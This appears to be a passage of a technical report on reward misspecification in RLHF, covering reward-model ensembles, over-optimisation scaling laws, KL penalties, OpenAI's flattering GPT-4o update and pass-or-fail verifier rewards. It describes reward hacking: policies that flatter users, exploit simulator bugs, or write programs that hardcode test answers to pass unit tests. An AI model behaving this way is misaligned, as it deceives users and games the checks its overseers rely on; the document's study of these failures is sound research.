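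Relearning did not always fail. In a smaller, 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarding corner, longer sampler training had no significant effect on the relearners, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one on a standard distance measure. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a simple world either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely. They also caution that their tasks have simple true rewards and that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

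### What new judgements can correct

The reward models in the 20-by-20 grid received new comparisons in each of 100 rounds, but false peaks remained.

Suppose the sampler enters an outside cell with a falsely high score. It stays there to collect the reward, so the next clips show it in that cell. Those clips lose comparisons with clips from inside, and the next update lowers the cell's score. After enough rounds the sampler leaves, and the process repeats if it finds another false peak. But a cell that the sampler never enters appears in no clip, so its score still depends on how the network happens to generalise. Updating therefore corrects the reward model only where the sampler has been. A relearner with different random weights, or a stronger algorithm, may go somewhere else, so retraining can also test for hidden peaks.

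The 2017 method trains several reward models and asks people about the clips on which the models disagree most. All the candidate clips come from the policy's own behaviour, so choosing among them more carefully cannot show people behaviour the policy has never produced. Ibarz and colleagues added another source of data, human demonstrations, in nine Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that explores at random almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, comparisons alone produced no progress, and adding demonstrations made learning possible.

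The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compares the current policy with a reference policy, which they acknowledge may not reveal every error. As an optional fallback, their algorithm picks the two most different policies among those that could still be optimal given the data so far, and collects comparisons between them. Their guarantees for this version cover only small, discrete problems in which the true return is a linear function of known features.

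If the reward model has ranked two behaviours in the wrong order, training can correct the mistake by raising the score of the better one or lowering the score of the worse one, and the comparison does not determine which. Their training objective favours lowering, because they assume that hand-written rewards are more often too high than too low.

Updating the reward model may not remove a false peak, even if the policy visits it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons between them and with the older data, and continued to train both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed poorly. The policy may have moved from one false peak to the next, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

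With the simulated hand, new clips could not have helped, because the human judges mistook the false grasp for a real one. OpenAI's system kept collecting judgements as the policy improved, and each such mistake would have raised the unintended peak.

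## Twenty-five reward models trained on the same preferences

In McKinney's grid world, averaging five networks prevented the false peaks that misled agents trained on a single network. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested the same remedy on language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They first measured how much reward models differ when trained on the same data. Their models are small by today's standards, but unusually, the team pretrained its own language models instead of starting from a published one.

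The team used T5, an early Google language model, in three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). For each size, they trained five copies from scratch on web text, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation, used people's comparisons. The third, summarising news without contradicting the article, used labels on single examples.

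On held-out data of the familiar kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across models:

| Size | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

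These figures alone give a developer no reason to prefer one seed to another. But when two large models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they agreed only 39 per cent of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 65 per cent of the time, and chance agreement would be about 6 per cent. For helpful replies, agreement was 41 per cent with different pretraining seeds and 58 per cent with a shared one.

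Disagreement about the winner can be harmless, because a set of 16 summaries may contain several good ones with nearly equal scores, and a tiny difference between models then decides which comes first. The scores other models give the winner are more informative. With 64 candidates, a large model gave its top-ranked summary 2.91 on average, compared with 0.79 for a randomly chosen summary. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the top-ranked summary 2.74, and models with a different seed gave it 2.35. Both scores are well above average, but about a quarter of the improvement over a random summary disappeared when the scoring model came from a different pretraining run.

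The comparisons thus determined the ranking of ordinary responses fairly well, but not which response would score highest. With only two candidates, large models with different pretraining seeds agreed 78 per cent of the time. Their disagreement about the highest-scoring response is an example of underspecification, in which models that are equally accurate on familiar data behave differently on unfamiliar data. Underspecification differs from partial identifiability, which persists even with unlimited data. Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons, so their results don't show whether more data would have increased agreement on the best response. Using larger models did not increase it. Agreement on the best of 16 summaries was 45 per cent for the base size and 40 per cent for XL.

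The team trained a policy on one of the reward models and, every 2,000 steps, sampled five summaries per post from it to check how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Training moves the policy towards text unlike anything in the comparisons, where scores depend on how each model generalises. It also moves the policy towards text that its own reward model overrates, but other models may not overrate the same text. Part of the drop in agreement may occur because the policy's five summaries of a post become more alike, so small errors are enough to change their order.

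### Offset, scale and order

Two reward models can give very different scores and still rank answers the same way. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 3. A model that scores them 9 and 7 differs only by an offset, the per-prompt constant that comparisons don't determine. A model that scores them 10 and 6 differs in scale. But a model that scores them 3 and 5 reverses the ranking.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, separate offsets from the rest. They trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons and applied them to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the preferred answer's score, and then of its lead over the rejected answer. An offset affects the score but not the lead. The averages, for scores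 on a scale from 1 to 20, were:

| Type of question | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning, most of the apparent disagreement came from each model shifting both answers' scores by a similar amount. If the models' errors on the two answers had been independent and equally large, the variance of one answer's lead over the other would have been twice the variance of a single answer's score, but the lead hardly varied. On ordinary chat, more than half of the variance remained. This remainder combines differences in scale with differences in ranking. For example, leads of 1, 3 and 5 points have a large variance but all favour the same answer.

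The ten models also shared one network. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete model, froze its network and fitted ten linear output layers on top, with 20,480 adjustable weights in total. All ten therefore used the same internal representation of the text, so separately trained models would probably differ more than the table shows.

Accuracy can hide such differences even on a benchmark. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five random seeds and found that their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the same test, varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on the Ties section, where questions have several equally correct answers, varied by 0.072. Repeating the training with one fixed seed reduced this variation to 0.008, so most of it came from the seed, not the hardware.

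Starting from an entirely different pretrained model can change which idea a reward model ranks highest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same leaning in the probabilities that the original language models assign to such words. In their own training experiments, the leaning persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. Both answers are reasonable, so neither peak is unintended, but the preference data evidently did not determine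 which answer ranked first, and pretraining did.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can score each response with a group of them, called an ensemble, and combine the results. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and compared four rules for combining the scores: the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. Offsets would distort some of these rules, so the team added a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

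Suppose five models score three summaries of the same post as follows:

| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Off topic | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Long, mostly copied | 6, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |

On its own, the first model would rank the off-topic summary first. All four rules remove this false peak and rank the good summary above it. But all four rank the copied summary first, because every member overrates it by about the same amount.

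The rules differ in how large an error they can tolerate. If the first model gave the off-topic summary 12 points instead of 8, its mean would rise to 3.2 and overtake the good summary's, while its median and minimum would not change. The minimum is instead vulnerable to a single score that is too low. If one model mistakenly gave the good summary 0, its minimum would fall below the off-topic summary's.

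In practice, the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, to judge how often the selected response beat one from the reference policy. With XL reward models and the mean as the rule, the results were:

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
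| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was the weakest overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models on summaries.

Reinforcement learning tested the ensembles harder because it moved the policy much further from the reference policy. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for replies from policies trained on base-size reward models at three KL penalty strengths λ. The ensembles again use the mean of their members' scores.

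| λ | Single model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three policies hardly differ. As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy deteriorates first, while the policy trained on the most varied ensemble keeps improving for longer before it also declines. The ensembles delayed this over-optimisation but did not prevent it. With the larger T5-XXL reward models, policies trained on ensembles with different pretraining seeds showed no such decline.

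T5-XXL may have scored all of these policies too highly, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was evaluating. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better of two responses. Its choices also favoured the ensembles but showed more over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast their results, which are based on human preference labels, with a more optimistic paper from the same year by Coste and colleagues, which used synthetic labels.

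### Penalties for disagreement

Coste's paper used a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, instead of the standard deviation, from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and this variance penalty are all special cases or approximations of one formula:

effective score = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members' scores r)

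One can derive the formula by imagining an opponent who shifts weight from members with high scores to members with low ones. Departing from equal weights counts against the opponent, and β sets how much. The result approaches the mean score as β grows, and the minimum as β approaches zero and all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL penalty's coefficient as the default for β, which leaves no extra number to tune.

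They illustrate the formula with ten models, eight of which score a suspect response highly. If those eight give it 2 and the other two give it −2, the mean is 1.2, and the effective score is 1.06 for β = 10, −0.46 for β = 1 and −1.60 for β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the bell-curve version gives 1.2 − 2.56/0.5 = −3.92, lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend that version for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent.

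How much a penalty helps in training depends on its form. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, give a simple example with three options, the worst of which has the least reliable score. When they drew noisy scores 1,000 times, a policy that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing at random in 39 per cent of the draws, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that took it into account.

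Banerjee and colleagues' risk-aware method divides the distance between a response's score and a weighted average by the variance. They trained policies on single members of a twenty-member ensemble, estimated the variance from the other nineteen, and counted how often the trained policy scored lower than the reference policy on a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. For a 7-billion-parameter policy at the largest permitted departure from the reference, this happened in 64 per cent of cases with ordinary training, 62 per cent with a variance penalty and 5 per cent with the risk-aware method. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 38, 37 and 25 per cent. The ensemble members averaged only 58.6 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the method's advantage may be smaller with better reward models.

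A poor estimate of the variance can be worse than no estimate. In simulations where Banerjee and colleagues knew the true rewards, ignoring uncertainty produced a policy worse than the reference 3.4 per cent of the time. Dividing by a variance estimated from three ensemble members raised this to 5.2 per cent. Using five members lowered it to 2.3 per cent, and twenty to 1.0 per cent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes also counting the uncertainty in people's preferences, and reducing the reward in proportion to both uncertainties.

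The theory behind the risk-aware method assumes that each model's score is the true reward plus random error that averages zero. The spread of the scores then indicates how far off a single score might be. A mistake that all the models share breaks this assumption. If all ten models in Hahami's example gave the suspect response a score of 2, the variance would be zero, so the effective score would be 2 for every value of β.

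### Peaks shared by all members

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such shared mistakes by comparing the trained policies' outputs with the human comparisons. In the conversation data, only about 8 per cent of replies were formatted as lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels did not obviously favour lists. Yet the policies trained on three of the five members produced lists about half the time, as did the policy trained on the ensemble's mean.

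When the policy trained on the ensemble, its Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying in the comparisons, but training amplified both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but also makes the summaries less informative. On this task, the ensembles improved little on single models, and using different pretraining seeds brought hardly any extra benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of saying less.

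They attribute the shared errors to the policy moving far from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls in the training data but underestimate it for text far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the example of correctness and length, five networks that had all learned the function 2l would give a long, worthless answer the same top score.

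Ensemble members that share a pretrained model have even more in common. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they learned from. The members of an ensemble built on one base model would therefore share this bias. Variety in pretraining helped most in 2023, but much later work leaves it out. A short survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) lists such methods, which are ensembles that share one network and differ only in their output layers, ensembles that add small sets of trainable weights to a common model, and methods that average several models' weights into one. All of these take much less compute than pretraining five language models.

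Another option is to penalise unfamiliarity directly, which Eisenstein and colleagues recommended for future work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal features for responses the policy wrote before it was trained on the reward. It lowers the reward of a new response as its features move away from that distribution, with more weight on directions in which the earlier responses varied little. Such a penalty can lower a false peak that every reward model shares, provided the responses at that peak have unusual features. It also penalises good answers that are unlike anything the earlier policy wrote.

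## How more optimisation or new weights change the winning peak

In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, policies trained on a single fixed reward model got worse as the KL penalty weakened. Which behaviour wins therefore depends on both the scores and how hard the policy optimises them. Developers who combine several rewards can also change which behaviour wins by adjusting the rewards' relative weights, without optimising harder.

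### The gold reward model experiment

Finding the point at which optimisation starts to do harm requires measuring the intended objective many times, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

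The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. They measured the distance from the reference policy as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold score, R, followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

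The constants a and b differ between proxies. Roughly, a sets how steeply the gold score rises at first and b sets how quickly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the reference policy's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would gain most at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000.

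Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score took longer to fall. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is not a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods.

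Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance. It only made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, much as early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. If developers do this k times at equal distances, and a and b stay the same each time, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k.

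### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally simple rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developers allow. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain.

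They derive the rule from a simplified model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The average gain over the reference policy can then never exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K imposes a limit because high rewards are rare under the reference policy, which does not depend on reward. Raising the average reward by z standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least z²/2, so a gain of 2σ requires at least 2 units and a gain of 4σ at least 8. M imposes a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so knowing more responses helps, but each additional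 one helps less.

If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.3σ and the useful KL budget to about 2.6. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain is about 4.2σ and the useful budget about 8.7, so five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 84 per cent. In best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 34 and 16,000 samples. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in step with log(pM), so doubling the comparisons justifies roughly doubling n. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since p is a stylised quantity with no obvious way to measure it, the rule can guide how the budget should grow but not how large it should be for a particular dataset.

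Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, so the smallest proxy's results don't show which of the two forms is better. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better, clearly so with noise-free labels.

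The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Two explanations for a falling gold score

The rising part of such a curve gives little information about peaks. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the rewards of different responses are unrelated, so there are no slopes to climb, but the model still predicts the √K growth that Gao and colleagues measured.

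The fall is more informative because simple noise would not produce it. Gao and colleagues prove that if the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attribute most of the fall to the policy moving outside the proxy's training data. Their example is a proxy that learns to score longer answers higher without limit, although past some point longer answers are no better.

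In this case, the policy climbs a single slope that leads the wrong way, as it did from (0.2, 0.3) in the worked example of correctness and length. But a policy could also move to another peak by switching from one kind of answer to a separate kind with a higher proxy score.

Such a move can be hard to see in average scores. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses is of an odd kind that gets the highest proxy scores but low gold scores. The response with the highest proxy score is then odd 1.6 per cent of the time with 16 samples, 63 per cent with 1,000 and almost always with 8,192. The winner for any one prompt switches abruptly from an ordinary response to an odd one, but the gold score averaged over many prompts declines smoothly.

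The formula that fits the curve does not settle the question either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

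Looking at individual responses from several stages of optimisation would help distinguish a drift from a switch between peaks. In a drift, most responses change together, so a chart of their lengths or gold scores has one hump that gradually moves. In a switch, the chart has two humps, and one grows as the other shrinks. One could also rewrite an early response into a late one in small steps and score every version with the proxy. A dip in the score suggests separate peaks, though a different route or kind of step might avoid the dip. A steady rise shows that a single slope connects the two responses.

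### Deflection, sudden changes and rare errors

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show that the true reward can rise and then fall without a second peak in tasks with finitely many states and actions. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each reward function as a direction in the space of action frequencies, where the possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the face, but it can fall as the policy moves along it. The proxy has one best corner in this space, or a set of tied ones, rather than separate peaks. As the proxy's direction turns away from the true reward's, the best corner stays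 the same up to a critical angle, at which the policy "snaps to a different endpoint". The true reward fell in 19.3 per cent of the paper's experiments. A rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Increasing a policy's capability sometimes changes its behaviour in a way that looks much more like a switch between peaks. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed, hand-written rewards in four simulated environments. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as capability increased, and in four of those it fell abruptly. One policy controlled a car merging onto a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars, although the intended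 objective was short journeys. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway kept their speed but the stopped car made no progress. Merging and stopping are different kinds of behaviour, as expected of two peaks, but the networks were trained separately, so the comparison does not show whether the proxy reward dips between the two behaviours. In an aeroplane game that rewarded surviving without shooting, however, larger networks usually scored better on the true reward too, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

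The analysis of regret showed that a KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting rare responses that the proxy overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this depends on whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that one response in a million has an error of 10,000 points. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand answers gains about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.006, and its other answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while the true reward stays near the reference policy's level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening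 the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that reward has no upper bound. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. For one of the models, the best text found by an automated search was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of roughly 0.02 points. Kwa and colleagues caution that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and that training may not find the harmful policies even where they exist.

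### The flattering GPT-4o update

In all these cases, the reward stays fixed and the policy optimises it harder or more skilfully. Changing the mixture of rewards can have a similar effect because it changes the scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed public account of such a change going wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It states that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour.

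On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said the update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check.

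OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Results on the standard evaluations were generally good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

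### When the winner changes

OpenAI's account contains no scores or weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in weights can reverse the outcome. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.6 on a reward for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. If the approval reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are

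Candid: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.95w = 0.7 + 0.25w

The two are equal when 0.55w = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.36. Neither reward has changed its opinion of either answer. How completely the policy switches depends on the KL penalty. The table assumes that the reference policy gives only these two answers, each half the time, and shows how often the optimal policy flatters at two penalty strengths λ:

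| Weight w | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattery, λ = 0.1 | Flattery, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 29% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.775 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 68% | 99.9% |

The behaviour changes gradually with w under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one, raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 turns a policy that rarely flatters into one that usually does. A developer who had tested only weights up to 0.3 would have seen little flattery.

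The switch also depends on how well compromises between the two answers score. Suppose a tactful answer, which praises the plan's good points and names its main flaw, scores 0.82 on both rewards. Its combined score is then 0.82 for every w, so it wins when w is between about 0.27 and 0.48. As w rises, the best answer changes from candid to tactful to flattering. With many such compromises, the best answer would change in small steps. If the tactful answer scored only 0.75 on both rewards, it would never win, and the policy would switch directly from candour to flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these happened to GPT-4o.

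### Combined rewards for image generators

Adding a reward can also move a policy away from an unintended peak. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, an automatic check of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. When GenEval was the only reward, the generators drew the right objects but often simplified the scene and left out the background, which GenEval does not check. After Liang and colleagues added HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images, the generators still drew the requested objects, but in richer and more natural scenes.

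The second reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe, but they could still take over with enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early. They tried a KL penalty, which slowed the growth of the reward. At similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar shortcuts. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping for language models.

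The improvement came with lower scores on GenEval and HPS than training on either reward alone. After 300 rounds of training, the larger of the two generators scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained only on GenEval, but 0.924 when trained with equal weight on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt. Its HPS score was 0.313 after training on all three, compared with 0.364 after training on HPS alone.

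A larger weight on HPS would not necessarily have produced better pictures. Liang and colleagues report that generators trained on human-preference rewards also develop shortcuts, collapsing into the few styles, colours and visual templates that the reward model favours. Increasing the weight might therefore restore the missing backgrounds but make the pictures look alike.

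## Pass-or-fail rewards: which of many equal maxima training reaches

In the business-plan example, one answer overtook another because its combined score became higher. Some rewards, however, take only two values. A verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Developers use verifiers to train language models in mathematics and coding, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Every response that passes is a global maximum, so the scores alone cannot determine which one the policy will learn to give.

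In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains that a policy maximizes expected reward exactly when all its responses pass. A policy that always gives the same passing answer therefore gets the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over every passing answer. If at least two responses pass, infinitely many policies reach this maximum.

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 9, 17 and 20. One program, the solution, searches for divisors. Another, the exploit, returns stored answers for the four test numbers and calls every other number composite. Both pass, so a policy that always writes the solution and one that always writes the exploit lie on the same plateau, although only the solution meets the intended objective.

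Dymetman notes that the same tie occurs with any reward that has several maximisers, so a learned scorer can produce it too. Many scorers use the sigmoid function to convert an internal value into a number between 0 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoids of 20 and 25 both round to exactly 1. A language model that marks answers out of 10 likewise ties all the answers it gives full marks.

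### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie. For a single prompt, the objective from the beginning of the report is

Σ π(y) R(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all responses y. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is R(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ, must therefore have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum that the discussion of regret described in words:

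π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman shows that no other policy does equally well. The objective for any policy π equals λ · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)), and the KL divergence is zero only if π and π* are identical.

Z cancels when one divides the probabilities of two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · e^((R(a) − R(b))/λ)

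GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy for any value of λ.

Suppose the reference policy writes the solution 9 per cent of the time, the exploit 1 per cent and a failing program otherwise. At the optimum, the solution is still nine times as likely as the exploit, but both are more common because probability shifts to them from the failing programs. By Dymetman's formula for the pass rate, a λ of about 0.23 makes 90 per cent of the programs pass, so the solution's share is 81 per cent and the exploit's is 9 per cent. As λ approaches zero, the shares approach 90 and 10 per cent. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, and sampling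 from the reference policy and discarding the programs that fail would give the same distribution.

The penalty thus preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities among passing responses, whether they are solutions or exploits. The reference policy might produce the exploit more often than the solution on a problem that is too hard for it, and the optimal policy would then produce them in the same ratio.

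A small difference in reward can overturn these preferences. Suppose the exploit earns 0.05 more than the solution, perhaps from a bonus for short code. With λ = 0.01, this multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the solution's by e^5, or about 148, so odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the solution become about 16.5 to 1 in favor of the exploit. An advantage of only 0.022 would have made the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with λ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, if two responses are otherwise equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Scoring two answers 0.90 and 1.00 therefore changes the optimum far more than scoring both 1.00.

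### Rescaling rewards to keep alternatives

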